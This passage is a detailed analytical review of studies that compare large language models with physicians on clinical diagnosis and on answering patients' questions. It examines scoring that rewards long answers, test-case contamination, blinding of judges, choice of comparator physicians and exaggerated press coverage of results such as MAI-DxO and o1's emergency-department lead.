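The management result, 89% against 34%, attracted the most attention and the most detailed objection. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a comment by allenlimd submitted to *Science* and reproduced online, argues that the scoring favours whoever writes the longest answer.

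Most items on the graders' checklist added points, and none subtracted them. One question, about a patient who was losing weight without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, and so did asking whether the patient could afford enough food. Unnecessary tests lost no points, so a physician who names the four tests that matter will score less than a model that names those four and 15 others. The question on antibiotics was an exception because it gave no points for clinically wrong options.

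The published cases had a similar weakness, because the model could list as many diagnoses as it liked and received full credit if the right one was anywhere among them. For one patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and referrals to four specialists. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. In a hospital, that plan would be expensive and would put the patient through a painful procedure for no benefit.

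This is a serious objection to the size of the gap, but length is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-4 can also write long answers, yet it scored only 42% on the same management cases. Measuring the effect of length would require limiting all the answers to the same number of items and grading them again. Brodeur and colleagues set such a limit in the emergency department, where each list could contain at most five diagnoses.

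allenlimd also sees a pattern across the experiments, in which the model's lead is large where the score rewards long lists and small where it rewards focused judgment. The evidence for this is weaker. One of the supposed tests of focused judgment is the count of dangerous diagnoses, but a longer list should help there too, and the model still had no significant lead. Another is the set of unreleased cases, where the estimated lead was about 20 points and the uncertainty was simply too great to confirm it.

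The comment's other main complaint is that the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different graders. allenlimd's summary mistakenly says the cases were different too, but the model answered the same vignettes as the physicians. The change of graders is a real problem, because if the new graders were even slightly more generous, that accounts for some of the model's lead.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge in their article that clinicians had tidied up many of the cases, so their results may overstate how well a model would do with the messy records of a working hospital. They also report no robust improvement over earlier models on the dangerous diagnoses or the 1994 cases.

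### Cases the model may have seen before

INTERNIST-1's developers knew what they had put into their program, but a modern language model's training data may include the test cases. If the model is recalling published answers, its score is weak evidence of how it would do with a new patient. Researchers call this problem leakage or contamination.

One way to check for memorisation is to compare the model's results on cases that appeared before and after its training cutoff, the date after which no new text went into its training data. The model cannot have memorised a case that appeared later. If it does much better on the older cases, memorisation is a likely reason.

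Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its cutoff (87 of 109) and 73.5% of those published after (25 of 34). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). This is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak because there were so few newer cases. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 10 points in favour of the newer cases to 23 points in favour of the older ones, so memory could have added quite a lot to the score without the test detecting it. The model was not relying on memory alone, however, since it still solved nearly three quarters of the cases it could not have read.

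The comparison also assumes that the older and newer cases are equally hard. Testing on unreleased cases avoids that assumption, so the six from 1994 are valuable even though there are few of them. They are difficult to replace because once researchers publish a case so that others can check the results, future models may train on it.

### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has outperformed physicians by a wider margin than any other machine on cases of this kind. Its developers described it in a 2025 preprint and published a newer version of the work in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases.

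*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, converts 304 consecutive *New England Journal* cases into interactive exercises. Earlier tests presented the whole case at the start. Here the physician or AI system begins with a summary of two or three sentences and has to ask questions or order tests to learn more. A separate language model holds the full record and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original article does not mention, this model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

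MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for errors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. The panel version identified that the patient had undergone gastric bypass surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

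In the preprint, a language model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers by comparing each diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that physicians had written. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, and 4 meant that some detail was missing but the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The best-performing version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the same model both produced and graded the diagnoses. To check the grading, Microsoft's own physicians scored 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 by human participants. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict. Kappa for agreement between o3 and the physicians was 0.70 on the system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the humans'.

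Nori and colleagues do not describe any blinding of the physicians who made this check. They apply the word "blinded" only to the participants, who did not learn whether their diagnoses were correct. Blinding would have been feasible with material like this. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article on Dr CaBot, another AI system for difficult diagnoses, reports that judges correctly identified whether a diagnosis and its reasoning came from a doctor or an AI only 26% of the time. Still, five disagreements in 112 are too few to account for the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians.

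### Which physicians, and what they could use

The choice of comparison group matters far more here than the scoring. For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The physicians attempted cases from the 56 most recent in the set and could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% across all 304 cases.

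The researchers imposed the ban because the original articles are online, and a physician with a search engine might have found the answer. But Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away textbooks and colleagues, both of which doctors routinely consult. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

The published version partly addresses this objection. According to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, physicians who could use textbooks and web searches got 36% right, compared with 22% for those who could not. MAI-DxO got about 83%. Reference material therefore closed about 14 points of a 61-point gap. It also reduced MAI-DxO's advantage from nearly four times the physicians' accuracy to a little over twice, although the AI system had not changed. Since the physicians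 with access got only 36% right, their searches had evidently not led them to the published solutions in most cases.

The physicians still worked alone and were still mainly generalists. 박 repeats a point from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged this, and asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. INTERNIST-1 had also been compared with stronger opponents, the discussants, and lost to them. A comparison with generalists cannot show whether MAI-DxO would do better against such opponents.

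The five-doctor design also contributed less to accuracy than the publicity might suggest. 字母榜 reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the cases and that the panel raised this to 83.2%, so most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model. The panel made a bigger difference to the estimated bill for each patient, which fell from $8,409 to $5,430. The bill was $4,725 for physicians who could look things up and $2,241 for a version of MAI-DxO with a budget, which still solved 80.9% of the cases.

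Test cases may also have leaked into a model's training data. In the preprint, the developers held back the 56 newest cases as a test set until they had settled their methods. The AI systems did at least as well on these as on the older cases, which is evidence against memorisation. However, only a majority of the 56 appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and the check covered only the models of the time. A newer model such as GPT-5 may have trained on cases that its predecessors could not have seen, so each new model needs a fresh set.

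### From hard cases to ordinary patients

Journals publish cases because they are instructive, so none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure how often the system would produce a false positive, which is a diagnosis of a disease the patient does not have.

Suppose one in every 1,000 patients who complain of tiredness has a certain rare disorder, and a program names that disorder in 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. The program would score 90% on a test made up entirely of patients with the disorder. Among 10,000 patients with tiredness, it would correctly identify nine of the ten who have the disorder and wrongly name it in about 500 others. Those 500 might face worry, expense and perhaps a risky procedure, and the test would not reveal these errors because it includes no patients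 without the disorder.

Hard cases may also be unfair to the physicians. A family doctor learns to suspect common diseases first, because that is usually right. In a set of rare cases, the same habit produces wrong answers, while a program that readily suggests unusual diseases does well. The 22% and 36% therefore don't measure how often these physicians misdiagnose their own patients.

The *Science* paper includes some evidence from patients with less unusual conditions. 字母榜 reports that on 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right about 80% of the time and physicians about 47%. The system's score barely changed from the published cases, while the physicians did considerably better than they had on those cases even with reference material. The system's lead therefore shrank from about 47 points to 33. That is still large, which makes it less likely that the system is good only at unusual cases.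 But 박 describes these as records of emergency admissions, and people who are admitted to hospital are sicker than most who see a doctor. The sample would therefore still include few patients with nothing much wrong, whose cases would reveal false alarms.

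## Answers to patients' questions on a public forum

Most questions that patients send to doctors have no published diagnosis to check a reply against, so experts have to judge the replies. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in a blinded comparison of this kind within weeks of its release.

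### ChatGPT against the volunteers

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question, and health professionals answer as volunteers after moderators have checked their credentials. Ayers and colleagues drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each a question and a physician's first reply. In December they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved its answer.

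The judges were five licensed health professionals from fields such as pediatrics and oncology. Three of them assessed each exchange, which produced 585 evaluations. They saw the question and both replies, with the replies in random order and phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. Each judge first chose the better reply, with no option to call a tie, and then rated each reply's "quality of information", from very poor to very good, and its "empathy or bedside manner", from not empathetic to very empathetic. The researchers converted both scales to scores from 1 to 5.

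The judges preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations, and it led on both scales:

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

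ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the physicians, and a quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. This difference in length makes the other rows hard to interpret.

### How length and tone get into the verdict

One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that the patient would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, described which symptoms would need medical attention and ended with reassurance. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply.

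Anyone who has read a few such pairs could probably guess which reply came from the chatbot, even though neither is labelled. Ayers and colleagues report no blinding check. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues ran one in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a similar study of questions about drugs. They had also removed revealing phrases from GPT-3.5's answers, yet each of their three judges identified the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of 70 pairs.

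Recognising ChatGPT would not necessarily have made the judges favour it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the Reddit exchanges in an experiment with 1,454 people recruited online. Each participant read one reply, imagined being the patient, and was told, truthfully or not, who had written it. Their average ratings for empathy were:

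| | Told a physician wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text raised ratings by about one point under either label, while the physician label raised them by about 0.3. The effect of the label is less certain because Ruben and colleagues excluded over a thousand recruits who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the stated author. If the original judges reacted in the same way, recognising ChatGPT's text would have lowered its ratings. But those judges were also co-authors of the study, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them, so the net effect is unknown.

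Length and tone also affect the score directly, whether or not the judge guesses the source. A longer reply has room for warning signs and explanations, which can make it better medical advice, and for sympathy and a tidy list of steps, which make it seem more considered. Ruben and colleagues had the replies coded for such features by research assistants who did not know a chatbot was involved. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more acknowledgment of the patient's feelings and a clearer structure. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, where the physicians averaged 2.42 out of 3 and ChatGPT 1.11.

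The same judge marks each reply for the quality of its medical information and for empathy, one after the other, so the reply's tone may influence the quality mark. Among the physicians' replies, the two marks had a correlation of 0.59. This could be because one mark influenced the other, or because physicians who took more care wrote replies that were both more thorough and kinder.

Judges rated information quality and empathy separately, but tone could still decide which reply they preferred. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The judges rated the physician's information 4.67 on average and ChatGPT's 4.33, yet all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored twice as high for empathy. The 78.6% preference rate therefore cannot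 be read as a measure of medical quality.

### Comparing replies of similar length

Ayers and colleagues tested the effect of length by looking separately at the physicians' longer replies. Judges preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was among the longest quarter. ChatGPT's margin over an even split fell from about 29 points across all replies to 12 points against the longest quarter.

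Restricting the comparison to the longest quarter of physicians' replies still leaves a difference in length, because that quarter began at only 62 words and many of its replies were much shorter than ChatGPT's. It also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a physician who writes more may also have thought harder about the question.

A more direct test is to ask the chatbot to write less. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average for the physicians' replies. Six cancer and palliative care physicians then served as judges, with three rating each reply on five-point scales. The table compares the chatbots' leads with those in the 2023 study:

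| | Chatbot's average words | Physicians' average words | Lead on quality | Lead on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Ayers and colleagues | 211 | 52 | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues | 136 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, Chen and colleagues | 140 | 125 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Claude, Chen and colleagues | 198 | 125 | 0.56 | 1.19 |

At nearly equal length, GPT-3.5 kept about half of its lead on empathy and less than a third of its lead on quality. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differed and the physicians in the cancer study wrote more than twice as much. Chen and colleagues had the judges rate medical accuracy separately. GPT-3.5's lead on accuracy was not statistically significant, but GPT-4's was, at 3.57 against 3.16. GPT-4's replies were about as long as GPT-3.5's, so length does not explain why GPT-4 did better. Claude largely ignored the word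 limit and had the biggest lead on empathy.

Longer replies seem to help most when the alternative is very short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Readers were more satisfied when clinicians' replies were longer, but the length of the AI's replies made no significant difference. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, had patients rate length on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. The physicians averaged 2.4 and the AI 3.4. Patients thus found the physicians too brief, and holding both sides to the physicians' length would hide a real fault in the physicians' replies.

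### Volunteers and clinicians at work

Physicians on r/AskDocs answer strangers' questions without pay. They cannot see the patient's medical record or examine the patient, and they have no responsibility for what happens next. Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians put less effort into anonymous forum replies than into messages to their own patients.

Studies of other advice sites suggest that the length of such replies depends heavily on who answers. On one site covered by *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*, physicians' average answer length ranged from 10 to 132 words, and the differences persisted among physicians who answered questions on the same topic. A forum reply may also be only the start of a conversation. Ruben and colleagues found that 12 of the 195 original replies asked for more information. That is often the right way to begin a consultation, but a judge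 who sees only that reply may consider it a poor answer.

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies of empathy and pooled the results of 13. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so they could compare studies that used different scales. ChatGPT's average lead was 0.87 standard deviations. The Reddit study's lead of 1.91 was the second largest of the 13.

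Clinicians were writing to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. In one, *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues had 16 primary care physicians assess replies to messages from a clinic's inbox. GPT-4's lead on empathy was 0.48, about a quarter of the Reddit figure, and the physicians considered its replies comparable in quality to the staff's. In the other, a dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues, the clinicians beat GPT-3.5 on empathy by 0.99. Two studies in different specialties cannot establish how much of the difference comes from the setting, but both suggest that volunteers are unusually easy to outperform.

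Krichevsky and colleagues used a far stronger comparator. Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a service that answers health professionals' questions about drugs. Its staff draft each reply and a senior physician must approve it. Drafting and approval together typically take 30 minutes to two hours. The researchers put 70 consecutive questions from 2023 to GPT-3.5 and used the same quality scale as Ayers and colleagues. The three judges preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Their median quality rating was 5 for the physicians and 2 for the chatbot, even though the chatbot's answers were again much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77.

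The comparator only partly explains the reversal. The questions were also harder, almost all came from physicians, and the researchers entered them in German, which made up little of the model's training data. The judges were again co-authors, and they recognised nearly all the chatbot's answers, so they may have marked them down for coming from a chatbot. Still, the result shows that judges do not always favour the longer answer.

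### Errors that a preference can hide

The judges of the Reddit replies had no reference answers. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody separately checked the replies for accuracy or invented facts, although judges could consider errors when they rated quality. Judges who do not look anything up will notice a mistake only if they already know the right answer, and mistakes are easy to miss in fluent, confident prose.

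In one of the published examples, a patient had swallowed a toothpick. The physician thought it had probably reached the intestines and advised going to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT gave similar advice about symptoms, but added that if there were none, it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had already passed through. However, a patient without symptoms may still have a toothpick in the gut that has not yet caused any damage. The judges all preferred ChatGPT's reply and rated its information 4.67 out of 5 on average. They may have noticed the claim and thought it unimportant, but the scores do not show whether they did.

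Krichevsky and colleagues asked their judges whether each answer contained factual errors. The most experienced judge found errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers, while the other two found them in 46% and 33%. The judges agreed almost completely on which answer was better, but much less on whether an answer contained an error. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.94 for the first question and 0.49 for the second.

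Two other investigators searched the answers for the most serious mistakes. They found that the chatbot had described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A patient on a forum might miss these errors, which a physician would probably catch.

More recent models have done well when judges rated accuracy separately. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, also used r/AskDocs, taking 50 questions from 2025. Four medical practitioners rated the replies in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 90% favourable ratings in nine of the ten areas and GPT-5 in seven. The physicians' replies scored significantly lower than the AI replies in every area except the use of references.

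This is better evidence of an advantage on medical content than the single quality score from 2023. But the judges still had no independently established answers, and the researchers kept the original formatting, so the judges could probably tell where each reply came from. Cornelisse and colleagues also say they included the physicians' replies as examples of what people find online, not as a benchmark of clinical care.

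### What patients make of the replies

Ayers and colleagues had good reasons for using the forum. They could not send clinic messages to ChatGPT because the service did not comply with US health privacy law, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions. The forum supplied real questions from worried people, in their own words. Other researchers could also reuse the material, as Ruben and colleagues did. A volunteer's reply is also the right comparison for someone whose alternative to ChatGPT is r/AskDocs.

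Tone matters in its own right, because a frightened patient may need reassurance, and a brusque reply can fail that patient even if every word is correct. Participants in Ruben and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT's replies higher on empathy, trust, and how much they would like a doctor to respond that way. Each participant saw only one reply, so ChatGPT's advantage did not depend on a side-by-side comparison of a long answer with a short one.

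People with a serious illness may be more discerning. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients assessed chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. On general patient education, the panel found the chatbot's replies about as complete and trustworthy as the physicians'. On medical decisions, 49% of the ratings called the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

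Ayers and colleagues proposed that chatbots draft replies for physicians to edit, and clinics have since tried this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care, in which physicians with access to GPT-4's drafts sent longer messages but spent no less time writing them. In the examples the researchers gave, the physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

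## Second opinions on emergency department patients

In the sixth experiment in Brodeur and colleagues' *Science* article, two physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, read the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and listed possible diagnoses for each. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. Unlike in most of the article's other experiments, the same judges graded human and machine work together.

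### What the physicians and models had to go on

A preprint of the article, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in detail. The researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period. The hospital had admitted all of them to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The researchers could not retrieve one record, so the preprint covers 79 patients. The published article reports on 76.

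The physicians and models received each record as it stood at three points in the visit. The first was triage, when a nurse decides how soon the patient needs a doctor. The record then held the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note, an urgency score and a presumptive diagnosis. The second was after the emergency physician's evaluation, which added a history, an examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third was admission, when the ward team had written its notes.

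Nobody tidied these records for the experiment, so they avoid one weakness of the published cases. But the treating doctors had already decided what to ask, what to test and what to write down. From the second time point onwards, their notes also included their reasoning about the diagnosis, so the physicians and models gave a second opinion after reading the first. A correct answer at admission might therefore be little more than agreement with the ward team.

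The comparison left out the treating doctors' own diagnoses, which seems a missed opportunity. MYCIN's evaluators had included the treatment each patient actually received among their ten prescriptions. Doing the same here would have shown how often either kind of second opinion improved on the first.

### Disguising and grading the lists

Language models and physicians write lists of diagnoses in different styles, so the researchers disguised who had written each list. Software extracted the name of each disease, and a separate language model spelled out abbreviations, turning "PE" into "pulmonary embolism". The judges saw only a ranked list of up to five diseases. An emergency physician on the team compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found one error, in which the software had listed follow-up tests instead of diseases.

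The limit of five stopped the models from scoring higher by naming 20 diseases, but the lists could still differ in length because a physician could stop at three. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of list length in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of published cases, by cutting a Google model's lists to the length of the clinicians'. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so list length may not have mattered much in Boston either.

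The judges were Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, two internists who were also authors of the article. Before anyone wrote a list, each judge read every patient's whole record, including later visits, and recorded a final diagnosis. They settled disagreements in person. The reference answer was therefore the patient's eventual diagnosis, which an expert could not always have known at the time.

The judges compared each list with that diagnosis using the Bond scale, named after the lead author of a 2012 study of diagnostic software. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related, 2 for something more loosely related, and 0 if nothing on it is close. There is no score of 1. Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as a success.

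The score does not depend on the order of the diagnoses in the list. One of the published cases in the preprint was an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview put anthrax first and the correct infection third, and scored 5. GPT-4 listed several other bacterial skin infections and scored 3.

### Nine patients and thirteen patients

The article gives its results as percentages, which convert into these numbers of patients:

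| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. At admission, it succeeded with only two more than the first physician. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at the third. They also report that o1 did better than GPT-4o overall.

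allenlimd, who objected to the scoring of the article's other experiments, considers this one its strongest. The comment argues that the model's advantage is greatest when information is scarce and shrinks as more arrives, and Brodeur and colleagues also describe the gap as widest at triage. The table supports this only in part. Against Physician 2, the lead grew from 13 patients at triage to 15 after the emergency evaluation, although the record by then held far more information. The clear narrowing came at admission, when everyone could read the ward team's assessment. Perhaps the extra facts helped the physicians catch up, or perhaps both sides were by then repeating the same good answer.

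allenlimd also writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list in 67.1% of cases. In fact that figure includes lists with the diagnosis in any of the five places, and lists that were only very close.

### How far the judges agreed, and whether they were blind

The two judges gave the same Bond score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51. This is probably a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one judge says 4 and the other says 5. If it gave credit only for identical scores, these figures would imply a chance agreement of just 7%. With five possible scores, chance agreement should be at least about 20% unless the judges used the scale very differently. The preprint describes weighted kappas for several of the other experiments.

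Moderate agreement seems normal for this kind of judgment. For *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on emergency records, two emergency physicians independently scored how each new finding changed the likelihood of several diagnoses. They gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time.

Kanjee and Rodman settled their disagreements by discussion, which determined 415 of the final scores. Choosing between a 4 and a 5 could not affect the result, because both count as success, but choosing between a 3 and a 4 could. If the judges had lowered five of o1's triage lists from 4 to 3, its lead over Physician 1 would have fallen from nine patients to four.

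As a blinding check, the judges also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI. One judge answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded.

The blinding mostly worked, and far better than in the studies of patients' questions, where the chatbot's style was often obvious. But if the reported percentages are of all the lists, as they appear to be, the first judge guessed on only 16.4% of them and was right about 93% of the time. Half the lists came from AI models, so chance would have given about 50%. That judge could evidently recognise roughly one list in seven. The second judge also made few guesses, and only a little more than half of them were right.

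The lists whose source the judges recognised probably didn't change the result much. Comparing disease names with a diagnosis they had already written down left the judges less room for prejudice than rating bedside manner would have, and both had to agree on the final score. But a judge with a weak hunch could easily answer "can't tell", so requiring a guess on every list would have been a more sensitive check of the blinding.

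### Two internists

The model was compared with specialists in internal medicine. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, objects that emergency physicians have much more practice at diagnosing patients from very little information. She adds that the internists did worse than the model at the two stages that emergency doctors usually handle, and about as well as the model at admission, which is part of internists' usual work.

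This is a good objection to any claim about emergency physicians, who might well have scored higher. The pattern across the three stages is weaker evidence for the objection, because the records also became more informative about the diagnosis and Physician 2 was still nine patients behind at admission. Choosing internists was defensible, because all the patients went on to medical wards or intensive care and so had the kinds of illness that internists treat every day.

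A separate problem is that this experiment compared o1 with only two physicians. The article's abstract mentions a baseline of "hundreds of physicians", but those took part in the earlier studies behind the other experiments. The two physicians differed by four patients at triage and by seven at each later point. A different pair might have matched o1 or fallen much further behind.

Emergency physicians also vary a great deal. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), four of them in China worked on 307 real cases of chest pain. Overall, they missed a dangerous diagnosis 33.6% of the time, but their individual rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. Comparing a model with the best two could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the worst two. All four were unfamiliar with the software, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

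### Naming the disease or finding the emergency

Panthagani mainly objects that an emergency physician's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. A physician who can list only five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain might include several rare but deadly conditions and leave out heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list fails on the Bond scale, even though it served the purpose of an emergency list. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses a deadly diagnosis.

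The objection has a little less force in this sample than it would in a whole emergency department. The hospital had admitted every patient, so few of them can have had a minor condition such as heartburn, and a list full of serious diseases was more likely to be right. But the Bond scale still penalizes a list as much for missing a urinary infection as for missing a blood clot in the lung. The article counted dangerous diagnoses separately in one of its case-based experiments, where o1-preview had no significant lead over physicians.

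Brodeur and colleagues concede that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and disposition (whether to admit a patient or send them home), and they call their experiment a proof of concept. They included this caveat in the preprint, before the headlines appeared.

A model that is good at naming diseases can still be bad at judging urgency. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, underestimated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies. For example, it advised patients with impending respiratory failure to be evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. Critics replied that the study's exam-style questions were unlike the way people use a chatbot. The study also tested a different product from o1, so it cannot show how o1 would have handled the Boston patients.

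### Text, one hospital and unexamined errors

The physicians and models in the experiment all worked from text, which put them on equal terms but took away much of what physicians are good at. In an interview for Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman said models are "not at all good" at looking at patients, hearing the hesitation in their voices or calling other people for information, though they are very good at combining information a physician has already gathered. The article makes a similar concession about sounds and images.

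All the cases came from one academic hospital in Boston. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary but doubted that results from Boston would tell doctors much about an elderly patient in London with a head injury. Faisal has an interest in this argument because he leads a project to build a European medical model, but the argument is sound. Even within that hospital, the sample excluded patients who went to surgery or went home.

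Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also pointed out, in the same comments, that the article does not analyse which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among older people, those who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance may vary with patients' characteristics, but their sample was too small to settle the matter. The model failed with 25 patients at triage, and dividing those by age or language would have left only a handful in each group. Answering Xing's question would require hundreds of patients at least.

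### What the article claimed and what the headlines claimed

The researchers toned down their claims between the preprint and the *Science* article. The preprint had "superhuman" in its title and reported superhuman performance in every experiment. In the *Science* article, they dropped the word and described o1 in the emergency experiment as "nominally better than or on par with" the physicians and GPT-4o. They still write in the abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, which is too strong because its lead at admission was not statistically significant. They conclude that hospitals should run prospective trials, in which researchers would follow new patients while doctors use the system.

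Press coverage went further, and Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, traced part of the exaggeration to the press release. It began with the claim that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", but the model made no decisions about anyone's care. The headline of Fortune's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) continued "in the ER", although the text correctly identified the doctors in the comparison as internists. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave the result as 67% against 55% "for physicians", omitting the second physician's 50% and so making the model's lead look smaller.

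The physicians did diagnose emergency patients, so these headlines are not exactly false, but most readers would assume that "doctors in ER diagnoses" meant emergency doctors. According to You Can Know Things, NPR and TechCrunch both changed their headlines, and NPR also issued a correction.

The researchers described their results differently. Rodman told NPR, in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." This is fair if it refers to diagnosis from written records, but a listener could easily take it to cover the whole job. He told Narang that good diagnoses on real records did not mean that deploying the model would improve patients' care. Peter Brodeur told DHInsights, in *AI vs. physicians* (2026), that the team was not suggesting AI was ready to replace physicians.

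### Newer models on emergency records

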